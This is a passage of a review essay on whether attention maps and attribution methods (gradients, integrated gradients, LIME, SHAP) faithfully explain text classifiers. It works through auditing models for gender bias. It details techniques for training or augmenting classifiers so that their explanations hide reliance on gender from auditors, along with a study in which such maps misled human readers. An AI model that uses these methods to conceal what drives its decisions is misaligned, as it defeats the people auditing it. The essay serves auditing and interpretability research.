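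The objection does not help someone who has to audit a finished classifier. A classifier with an attention mechanism that the task does not need still produces an attention map that looks like any other. To apply the test, an auditor needs the training data and has to train a second classifier with equal attention weights.

The next test measured how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers per task that differed only in their random seeds. On the short reviews, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. For patients without diabetes, ordinary retraining gave very different weights, so a search that finds different weights for the same texts is less impressive. The weights may still be poor explanations in those cases, because a doctor who sees the weights from one run has little reason to trust them if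 another ordinary run highlights different words in the same discharge summary.

### Frozen weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that learned them. They built a small network that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and they imposed a fixed set of attention weights on it during training and testing. In the table, the "BiLSTM" column uses weights from the ordinary classifier, and the "adversary" column uses weights from a classifier they had trained to have different attention.

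| Task | Equal weights | Own learned weights | BiLSTM | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the BiLSTM classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself. Ordinary attention is therefore not arbitrary and tends to fall on words that are informative on their own. But the result doesn't show that the BiLSTM classifier relies on those words. It might predict from information that its encoder has spread over the whole text, even if its weights are useful to a simpler network.

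The adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of the four tasks, all but anemia, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few highly predictive words in the anemia summaries make the ordinary weights hard to replace, and that the adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original ones and remained useful.

### An adversary trained end to end

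To find out whether one model could produce misleading weights for a whole dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary $a$ to copy the predictions of an ordinary classifier $b$ while moving its attention away from that classifier's. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{a,j} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,j}}{\alpha_{b,j}}$$

TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the adversary puts weight where the ordinary classifier puts little. A larger $\lambda$ makes different attention more important relative to matching predictions.

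The next table shows the adversary at $\lambda = 0.001$, the setting that supplied the weights for the small network.

| Task | F1 of the ordinary classifier | F1 of the adversary | Divergence of their weights (maximum 0.693) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

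On the IMDb reviews, the adversary did as well as the ordinary classifier even though its weights were almost as different from that classifier's as they could be. At a divergence of 0.691, its score fell only to 0.888, still slightly above the 0.879 for equal weights. For diabetes, however, the adversary could reach a divergence of 0.409 without losing accuracy, but at 0.646 it did worse than a classifier with equal weights.

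Wiegreffe and Pinter had said beforehand that if attention could move a long way before the predictions began to change, this would support the claim, which they dispute, that attention is not an explanation. Most of their curves had this shape. They grant that the weights are easy to manipulate but think the effect was greatly exaggerated in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search.

Their argument then depends on the small network, where the adversary's weights mostly failed. They infer that, during ordinary training, the attention mechanism learns something real about which words matter, and that the adversary's weights lose this information. The inference is reasonable for ordinary training.

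But the small-network test might not detect a more selective manipulation. Pruthi and colleagues' attention penalty takes weight away from gender indicators but not from other informative words. A small network guided by such weights would mainly lose the gender indicators, so its accuracy in the surgeon task would probably drop by only about as much as it would from anonymising them, 2 to 3 points. Pruthi and colleagues did not run this test.

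### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

The experiments reflect a disagreement about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights provide "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They cite definitions under which an explanation only needs to be a plausible account of a decision, like the stories people tell about their own past actions. Under such a definition, finding alternative weights does not show that the original weights fail as an explanation, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the account plausible.

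They agree that if an explanation must show which words are responsible for a prediction, attention does not explain a model that can produce several very different attention maps for the same prediction. They write that their own adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention.

The argument works better for highlighted words than for unhighlighted ones. If a map shades "medicine", and deleting "medicine" would change the prediction, then the map shows one correct reason, even if it leaves out others. But an auditor checking for gender bias usually wants to conclude from a pale "she" that the classifier did not use the word. That conclusion is justified only if the map shades every important word. If the map is only one of several possible explanations, "she" may well be highlighted in another.

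Later researchers have used the argument without making this distinction. Pawar and colleagues cite it to justify highlighting sentences in legal cases, although they also ran the erasure test described earlier. One good explanation may be enough for a lawyer who wants to find a relevant passage quickly.

### What deceptive training adds to the dispute

Pruthi and colleagues shared one of the objections to Jain and Wallace, that nobody would ever rely on the alternative weights as explanations because the model does not produce them. The classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues manipulated avoid this objection because they produce the misleading weights themselves, for every text they process, through the same attention mechanism that makes the predictions.

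Pruthi and colleagues' experiments still differ from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary in their tasks and in the words they target. Nobody knows which words a classifier must use in the film reviews, so when two attention maps differ, nobody can say which is wrong. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks where they knew certain words were needed for high accuracy, then moved attention away from those words. The adversary's weights mostly concentrated on a single uninformative word, which also made its maps less believable to people.

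On the gender tasks, the ordinary classifiers put much of their attention on the gender words they needed, so an auditor with their attention maps would have correctly concluded that they relied on them. These results don't show that attention weights mislead in models trained without manipulation.

The ordinary classifiers on the other two tasks give less support to attention as an explanation, and Pruthi and colleagues hardly discuss them. In the sentiment task, the film review makes up 45.5% of the words and received 48.4% of the attention in the embedding classifier, so the uninformative Wikipedia sentence received more than half without any manipulation. The vectors for its words may have had almost no effect on the prediction, but the attention map would still have been misleading. In BERT, the review received 59.0% of the attention, averaged over heads.

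In the admissions task, the student's rank and percentile received 2.3% to 4.9% of the attention in the ordinary classifiers, with BERT again averaged over heads. Training without them lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 6.5 points. These entries make up 1.6% of the words, so they received more than a proportional share of attention, but few readers of an attention map would guess that they mattered so much.

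Pruthi and colleagues conclude that any insight from attention depends on knowing the training objective. Their experiments support this, because two classifiers with the same design, data and accuracy had opposite attention maps when only the loss differed. To use the maps as evidence, an auditor would need the training code and some assurance that the developer used it, or would have to retrain the classifier.

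Attention weights can be a poor explanation even when a classifier is known to have been trained with an ordinary objective. Jain and Wallace trained all their classifiers this way, as did Serrano and Smith, and with a recurrent encoder the attention weights still agreed poorly with other measures of importance.

### The evidence up to 2022

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the large literature that the dispute had produced. The review found that researchers used different tasks, networks and definitions, and often did not cite one another. It supports some claims of each side.

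Several studies in the review add evidence against attention as an explanation. Mohankumar and colleagues also shuffled the weights of recurrent classifiers and saw little change, and they found that on several datasets much of the attention goes to punctuation. Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem to the encoder, which gives all the words of a text roughly the same influence on the prediction, as in the example where every position has the same pull.

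Whether attention explains a model's predictions also seems to depend on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the learned attention weights has little effect when the input is a single text, as in sentiment classification, but clearly harms performance in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. Occupation classification takes a single biography as input, so it belongs to the group where the evidence for attention as an explanation is weaker, at least for recurrent networks. Vashishth and colleagues found that the result for single texts does not extend to networks like BERT, which apply attention repeatedly inside the encoder.

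Other studies questioned the tests. Neely and colleagues compared attention with several established explanation methods, found only slight agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging explanations. This weakens the correlation results, the one part of Jain and Wallace's paper that Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing. The criticism applies less to the removal tests because they measure how removal affects the decision.

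Bibal and colleagues do not decide which side is right. They recommend agreed definitions and common test conditions. They also favour two of the possible remedies. One is effective attention, the correction that Brunner and colleagues suggested, and the other is supervised attention, which trains a model to highlight the words that people would highlight.

### Training attention to look right

Ordinary attention often does not match the words people would highlight. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first presented in 2021) compared attention with the words annotators marked when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found only a loose relation. A simple rule that scores words by their similarity to words in the other sentence came closer to the annotators' choices.

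Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tried to improve the match through training. They used BiLSTM classifiers for hate speech, restaurant reviews and sentence comparison, and added a second term to the usual loss:

$$L' = L + \lambda L_a$$

One version of $L_a$ penalises attention that is spread over many words, another rewards agreement with human highlights, and the third rewards agreement with a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. All three made the maps somewhat more plausible, but each had a drawback. The penalty could concentrate attention too much. At $\lambda = 0.06$, one map for sentence comparison showed only "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and the F-score over the dataset fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. Training on human highlights also lowered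 performance on sentence comparison, and the rule had little effect on the hate speech task.

A deeper encoder made the attention maps less plausible, whichever term Nguyen and colleagues used. Their preliminary experiments with BERT-like networks gave them little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights.

The loss has the same form as the one Pruthi and colleagues used for deception. People seldom highlight "she" as a reason for calling someone a surgeon, so training attention towards human highlights could lower the weight on gender indicators while the classifier went on using them, even if the developer did not intend to deceive anyone. Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility and classification performance, but did not test whether the new attention maps were more faithful.

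*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) describes a training penalty that concentrates a language model's attention on blocks of related words. It argues that the resulting attention is the actual mechanism by which the model processes information, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". But a manipulated classifier's attention weights are also part of its computation, and they still mislead readers about which words matter.

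Training attention can improve faithfulness. *CAMAL* (2026) trains image models to attend to regions that a mask marks as relevant. When the researchers removed parts of an image in order of their attention, the model's confidence fell faster than with earlier methods of training attention, and it rose faster when they restored the parts. The masks in these image tasks mark the right object. An occupation classifier has no equivalent mask, because one that leaves out gender indicators marks what the developer wants the model to use.

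### Interventions in newer models

Recent work has moved from comparing attention with other scores to changing part of the model and measuring the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that switch off one attention head at a time. In BERT, most of the 144 heads contributed little on their own, and the heads with the largest attention weights were not necessarily the most important. This method can underestimate a head's importance when two heads do the same job, because removing either one changes little even if the model needs one of them.

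Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights of four language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation would help a model use earlier text. Before the softmax, they added a constant $\delta$ to the score of each such token:

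$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\exp(e_j + \delta B_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k + \delta B_k)}$$

$B_j$ is 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others. At the strongest setting, $\delta = 2$, the average attention they received rose by 16% to 24%. Two of the models did not significantly improve. A third, OPT-1.3B, got slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones. The largest model appeared to get worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

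Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help some of the models. Dangal and Shakya suggest that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. This fits the manipulated BiLSTM classifier, where the vectors of neighbouring tokens contained the gender information. But the evidence is limited, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while much of the missing improvement is at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. A 24% change is also tiny compared with the effect of the attention penalty, which reduced some attention masses more than ten-thousandfold.

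*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word that an instruction tells them to avoid. In cases where the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both failures and successes, and attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. An observer could not have identified the failures by lower average attention to "Do not" or higher average attention to the forbidden word, although averaging might have hidden differences in single heads.

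Other tests support attention as an explanation. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts irregular time series, such as measurements taken at uneven intervals. The researchers followed Serrano and Smith's method. They set the three largest weights to zero and rescaled the others, and the prediction error rose clearly and consistently. They call the weights faithful. The test supports this for variables with large weights but does not show that the model ignores variables with small ones.

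The same attention mechanism can also pass this kind of test in one setting and fail it in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares attention with the effect of intervening on each input in a model that detects fake voice recordings. The correlation was 0.62 in one test setting and −0.28 in the other, where it was not statistically significant. The attention maps were numerically stable in both, so an auditor could not have used their stability to tell which maps to trust.

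### The positions in 2026

Few recent papers on either side argue for the simplest version of that side's view. On the sceptical side, Dangal and Shakya call average attention largely descriptive, a by-product of computations elsewhere in the model. On the other side, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes the controversy as ongoing but reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. Bibal and colleagues found no such consensus in 2022, and later work does not suggest one.

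Taken together, Kadem and Zheng hold that attention is a partial but valuable signal once someone has tested it by intervention. The researchers who studied fake voice recordings likewise advise against reading an attention map as an explanation until an intervention confirms that the model depends on what the map highlights. This position fits the mixed results best and agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure faithfulness for a given model and task.

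Serrano and Smith's test changes the attention weights but not the encoder's output. An auditor using it would therefore miss gender information that an encoder has copied into other words' vectors, as in the manipulated BiLSTM classifier.

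## Experiments with other explanation methods on gender-biased classifiers

An auditor who distrusts attention weights can use another feature attribution method, such as gradients or LIME, which should still detect that a classifier trained with the attention penalty relies on "she". But a developer who can guess the auditor's method can train the classifier to hide its reliance from that method instead. Researchers have done this with several popular methods, in one case on the same task, telling surgeons from physicians.

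### How the methods score a word

Gradient attribution uses the slope of a model's output for each word's vector. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, multiply each slope by the word's vector and turn the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_j|}$$

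Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the model's predicted label. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the result over several copies of the text with random noise added.

Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a text whose word vectors are all zero, to the real text:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

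The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline.

LIME deletes random words from a text, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and fits a linear model to the outputs. SHAP also runs the classifier on altered inputs, but it averages the change a word makes to the output over different combinations of the other words. An auditor can use both methods without access to the classifier's gradients or other internals.

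### LIME on attention-manipulated classifiers

The invented text "She practices medicine" shows what LIME should find after an attention penalty. In the manipulated classifier, "She" had an attention weight of 0.009 and a pull of 200 towards "physician". The table gives the probability of "physician" for all eight versions of the text, counting an empty text as 0.50.

| Other words left in the text | With "She" | Without "She" |
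|---|---|---|
| "practices" and "medicine" | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| "medicine" | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| "practices" | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.59 |

If all eight versions count equally, the linear model gives "She" a coefficient of 0.38, the difference between the two averages. "Medicine" gets 0.07 and "practices" gets −0.05. The real tool gives more importance to versions close to the original. "She" stands out partly because deleting the other words raises its attention weight, so its large vector contributes more to the output.

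The replication team at the University of Amsterdam applied LIME to the embedding and BiLSTM classifiers to test whether explanation methods other than attention can also be deceived, and published examples of explained texts. Such examples can show how LIME scores a pronoun in one biography, but an auditor would need to know how often it gives pronouns similar scores across a whole test set.

### A second network with misleading gradients

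To manipulate gradients, Wang and colleagues leave the biased classifier as it is and add the output of a second, smaller network $g$:

$$\tilde{f}(y \mid x) = f(y \mid x) + g(y \mid x)$$

They train the second network to have large gradients on words of their choice and to give all classes nearly the same score. Adding these scores to the first network's doesn't favour any class, so the combined model makes the same predictions as the first network. But the combined model's gradient is the sum of the two networks' gradients, so it comes mostly from the second network, whose gradients are much larger.

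A function can be nearly constant and still have steep slopes. For example, $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10.

For their case study, the researchers followed the setup of Pruthi and colleagues, including the exaggerated gender imbalance, but used far fewer biographies (5,634 for training and 313 each for validation and testing). The biased classifier was the smaller version of BERT. The second network drew the gradients towards stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". They had trained this network on film reviews and reused it here, so a developer could attach a ready-made network to a new classifier.

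Accuracy on the validation biographies was 95.85% before the change and 95.53% after it, a difference of one biography in 313. The next table shows the average attribution to a gender pronoun and, in brackets, how far this was above or below the average for all words.

| Method | Biased classifier | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.017 (+15.2%) | 0.006 (−55.9%) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (+17.1%) | 0.007 (−51.3%) |
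| Integrated gradients | 0.021 (+42.7%) | 0.023 (+53.9%) |

Under plain gradients, the stop words' share of the attribution rose from 15.7% to 62.0%. A stop word ranked first in 87.9% of the biographies, up from 2.9%.

Before any manipulation (first column), plain gradients gave a gender pronoun only about 15% more attribution than an average word, which an auditor could easily overlook. In Pruthi and colleagues' ordinary BERT classifier, gender indicators received about twice their proportional share of attention, averaged over heads. The samples and word lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gradients were a weaker warning sign than attention even in a classifier that had not been manipulated.

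Wang and colleagues don't measure how much their classifier relies on pronouns, but it very likely relies on them to some extent, because Pruthi and colleagues' similar BERT classifiers lost accuracy without gender words.

The second network also distorted the results of tests that rerun the model on altered text but use its manipulated gradients to choose which words to alter. One such test, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest attribution until the prediction changes. For film reviews, this left only stop words in 28.3% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the original classifier.

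### Why integrated gradients held up

Wang and colleagues explain the resistance of integrated gradients by implementation invariance, which means that two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. The merged classifier's outputs are close to the original's, so its attributions are close too. This can't be the whole explanation, because identical functions have identical slopes, so plain gradients have the same property.

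The results seem to depend on how each method reacts to a small difference in output. A plain gradient is the slope at a single point, where a tiny ripple can be very steep. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path, so the ups and downs of a ripple mostly cancel. In the example of $0.01 \sin(1000x)$, the integral of the slope from 0 to any $x$ is never larger than 0.01.

With several words, this limit applies only to the total, so the second network could still add a large positive score to one word and a large negative score to another, as long as the two scores cancel out.

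The researchers did succeed in manipulating integrated gradients when they first trained the original classifier to have small gradients everywhere and then added the second network. This table shows how often integrated gradients ranked the first word of the text highest when they trained the second network to draw attribution to that word.

| Task | Original classifier | With the second network | With small gradients and the second network |
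|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

Accuracy fell by less than half a point on both tasks. The attributions are shares of a total, so shrinking the first network's gradients probably makes the second network's remaining contribution a larger share. The effect was large for film reviews and slight for sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this version on the biographies, so the pronouns' high score of 0.023 comes from the weaker of their two manipulations.

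### Manipulation aimed at LIME, SHAP and several methods at once

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that detect these inputs and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real inputs. In a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the biased rule used only gender. LIME nevertheless ranked the loan rate as a percentage of income as the most important feature for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did not rank gender first for 85%. The classifier built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule for every test applicant, but the one built to fool SHAP did so for only 80%. Slack and colleagues tested only tables of numbers, but a similar attack on text seems possible because deleting words from a biography also produces unnatural inputs.

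Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, instead changed the training. To conceal unfairness from "multiple explanation methods", as their subtitle puts it, they added a term to the loss that penalises attribution to a sensitive feature, much as the attention penalty does for attention. Their tasks were simple, however. When Wang, Tuyls and colleagues tried this kind of training on language models in preliminary experiments, it noticeably lowered accuracy. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) later adapted the 2020 method in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*.

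Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that such manipulation is possible for a wide range of classifiers. They assume that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a classifier's predictions on real data determine its slopes along that part but not in all other directions. For any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another that gives the same outputs on the data but has a gradient explanation close to a chosen target. Text seems to leave at least as much freedom to change the slopes, since real texts are isolated points in the space of word vectors.

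Their example is a bank that scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 times income minus taxes is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any score. For a man with an income of 1, the arithmetic is:

| Feature | Value | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
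|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | −1,000 | −400.0 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

A bar chart of the new contributions would show two huge bars for income and taxes and almost nothing for gender. But the income and tax contributions cancel in the total, the weakness described above, so gender still decides nearly every application. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly the same contributions because the model is linear.

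Anders and colleagues' theorem covers only gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score back through the network layer by layer. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes the work more broadly, as an impossibility result under which no explanation method of a broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues also propose a repair that keeps only the part of the explanation that points along the real data, and they report that this makes the methods significantly more robust.

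### Attributions in models nobody manipulated

Even an explanation method that no developer has attacked may explain a biased classifier badly. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) studied this in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, using 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations in De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset.

The researchers first exaggerated the bias with a version of the training data in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary classifier then recognised none of the male nurses in the test data. LRP gave high scores to the words responsible. "She", "mrs." and "her" counted in favour of "nurse" for women, and "he" counted against it for men. When the researchers replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones, the F1 score for male nurses rose from 0 to 61.5, which confirms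 that these words had caused the failure.

With the natural imbalance, they asked whether fairer classifiers also have better explanations. Their fairest classifier had F1 scores for men and women that differed by 1.0 point, and its top-ranked words covered 49.4% of the words people had marked as reasons. The ordinary classifier had a gap of 2.0 points and covered 52.0%. Across all their methods, fairness and explanation quality appeared unrelated, so an auditor shouldn't take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign of a fair classifier.

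Brandl and colleagues' measure of faithfulness is less informative. To compare all the classifiers in the same way, they tested the highlighted words on a separate, larger classifier. This test shows whether the words reveal the occupation, but not whether the classifier under study used them.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a task for which they know the relevant words. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier has to identify the version. Since the versions differ only in the altered words, a good explanation method should put most of its attribution on those words.

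Integrated gradients did best on every BERT model tested, followed by LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. But when only the words for the sentence's subject were changed, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on those words. No method did as well as a list of words ranked by their statistical association with the label, which doesn't use the model.

A low score in this benchmark may occur because the explanation method is wrong or because BERT really does react to stereotyped words such as "kitchen" as a result of its original training data. Retraining or adjusting BERT's word vectors raised the scores, which suggests that the second cause contributes. Wilming and colleagues warn that developers can't tell from the attributions alone which cause is responsible.

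Explanations may also be better for one gender than for the other. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, to five language models. They used a set of stereotypes, a dataset of criminal records and the GECOBench sentences, and scored each explanation on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% showed a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

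The gaps persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on the balanced sentences alone, so biased pretraining data can't be the only cause. Integrated gradients had the fewest sizeable gaps, in 49% of its runs, compared with 57% for LIME and 59% for SHAP. In most of these tasks gender was the label or nearly determined it, and gaps were less frequent for the criminal records, where gender mattered less. An auditor of an occupation classifier might see smaller gaps, but a higher average score for "she" than for "he" could still come partly from the explanation method.

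Explanation methods can also attribute predictions to features the model does not use. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, gave the test data a new feature that correlated with a model's predictions but had played no part in its training. They designed the experiment so that the feature did not change the predictions, yet LIME and SHAP tended to assign it some importance.

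### Finding the biased predictions

The most direct recent test of attributions as a bias detector comes from work on hate speech. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues took online comments that mention a race, gender or religion and replaced the group's name with the names of other groups. They measured how much the probability of the predicted label changed, and called this individual unfairness. They then checked whether the group's name also had a high attribution in the predictions that changed most.

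They generally were for the best methods. Occlusion, a form of leave-one-out, worked best on BERT, while the length of the gradient worked better on the language model Qwen3-4B. Methods that also try to determine whether a word counts for or against the label did considerably worse. For example, one such method got the pronoun's direction wrong in "She practices medicine".

The next table covers 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race. The last two columns give the average individual unfairness in percentage points.

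| How predictions were flagged as biased | Number flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half by gradient length | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Judgment of GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Judgment of Qwen3-4B itself | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |

Gradient length separated the two groups almost perfectly, while asking a much larger language model for its opinion missed most of the unfair predictions.

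Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues compared them with measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments. No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement, and many took more computation. The same objection applies to flagging single predictions, because the researchers needed a list of group names to look up the attributions, and an auditor with such a list can replace the names and observe the change directly. Occlusion is itself a test of this kind, so its success is unsurprising.

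The same study comes closest to a systematic test of other explanation methods on models with suppressed attention. The researchers trained BERT with a penalty like the one Dimanov and colleagues used, applied to the attention or another attribution score that the group's name received. They set the penalty's strength to make the model fairer, and it did on many measures. They then tested whether attributions could still identify the remaining unfair predictions. Attention became much worse at this, particularly when the penalty had been on attention, while occlusion and gradient length were hardly affected.

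Integrated gradients became less reliable after penalties on gradients. In the biography case study, by contrast, integrated gradients remained reliable and plain gradients failed. Which method is reliable evidently depends on how the model was changed. These models were also an easier test than a deceptive model would be, because nobody had tuned the penalty to hide bias.

### Using several methods

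Wang, Tuyls and colleagues advise auditors to use several analysis techniques, as different from each other as possible. They expect that their second network would not affect LIME and SHAP, since neither uses gradients, but they did not run either method on the biographies. Slack and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested their own attack on a dataset of criminal records. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees.

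The biographies case study also shows why auditors need to compare dissimilar explanation methods. Two of the three methods, the gradient method and SmoothGrad, ranked pronouns well below the average word, so an auditor who went with the majority would have cleared the classifier. But these two methods are similar and failed together. Integrated gradients gave a different result, which was the useful signal. Such disagreement doesn't prove manipulation, since established methods often disagree about models that haven't been manipulated, but it is a good reason to test the pronouns directly.

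No one appears to have shown a single text classifier for which attention maps, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give misleading results. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues left open whether a developer could combine the separate manipulations. Combining at least two of them seems feasible, because the attention penalty changes a classifier's weights during training and the second network can be added afterwards.

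In theory, the bank's loan model hides gender from more explanation methods. Gradients and integrated gradients both rank gender far below income and taxes, and LIME probably would too, since it varies income and taxes separately. Gender's contribution is still 0.9 in each case, so an auditor who read that number, instead of its rank or share, would see that it had not changed. Comparing applicants who differ only in gender would also show this, and anyone who can run LIME on a model has enough access to make that comparison.

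## Experiments on what people conclude from highlighted words

Hiding a word from an explanation helps a developer only if it changes what readers believe. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with three graduate students, who read biographies with shaded words and said whether they suspected that gender had influenced the predictions. Other researchers have asked hundreds of people related questions, but used different kinds of explanation.

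### Three students and three kinds of attention map

The students were proficient in English and did not know about the research. Each example consisted of a biography, with words shaded according to their attention weights, and the label (physician or surgeon) that a BiLSTM classifier had predicted for it. The students judged 50 examples from an ordinary classifier, 50 from a classifier trained with the attention penalty, and 50 from an adversarial classifier trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. All three classifiers were about 96% accurate. The researchers varied the order of the sets between students.

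The instructions described the shaded words as those "thought to be responsible for a particular prediction", with darker shades for more emphasis. After each example, the students said whether they thought the person's gender had influenced the prediction. At the end of each set, they rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model's predictions, from 1 (the words do not determine the prediction) to 4 (they significantly determine it). Pruthi and colleagues asked for this rating once per set because a reader needs several examples to judge it.

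| Attention map | Answered that gender influenced the prediction | Average trust rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Adversarial | 0% | 1.00 |
| With attention penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The students almost always gave the same answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure covers all 150 examples, they disagreed on only about two. They may have followed a simple rule, such as answering "yes" whenever a gender word had dark highlighting.

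The two kinds of altered map removed suspicion equally well, but the students believed only the maps made with the attention penalty. The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which gives no reason to call someone a physician. The penalty takes weight only from the gender words, so the map still highlights "medicine" and looks much like an ordinary map with the gender words left unhighlighted.

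### How much the students' answers show

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their method deceived people into thinking that the biased predictions did not depend on gender, but the wording of the answer options supports only a weaker conclusion. The "no" option read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", which a careful reader could choose without believing that the model ignored gender. The students seem to have read it this way, since all three gave the adversarial maps the lowest possible trust rating yet answered "no" for every example. This might still be enough for a developer who has to satisfy a regulator, because a regulator with no grounds for suspicion may well stop investigating.

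The question also named gender, which told the students what to look for and probably raised the 66% for the ordinary maps. But it makes the 0% for the penalty more striking, because people who are looking for gender bias should be harder to reassure.

The study had no set of examples without shading, so it doesn't show how often the students would have suspected gender from the biography and the label alone. We also can't score their answers as right or wrong, because Pruthi and colleagues did not establish which of the 50 predictions would have changed with different pronouns.

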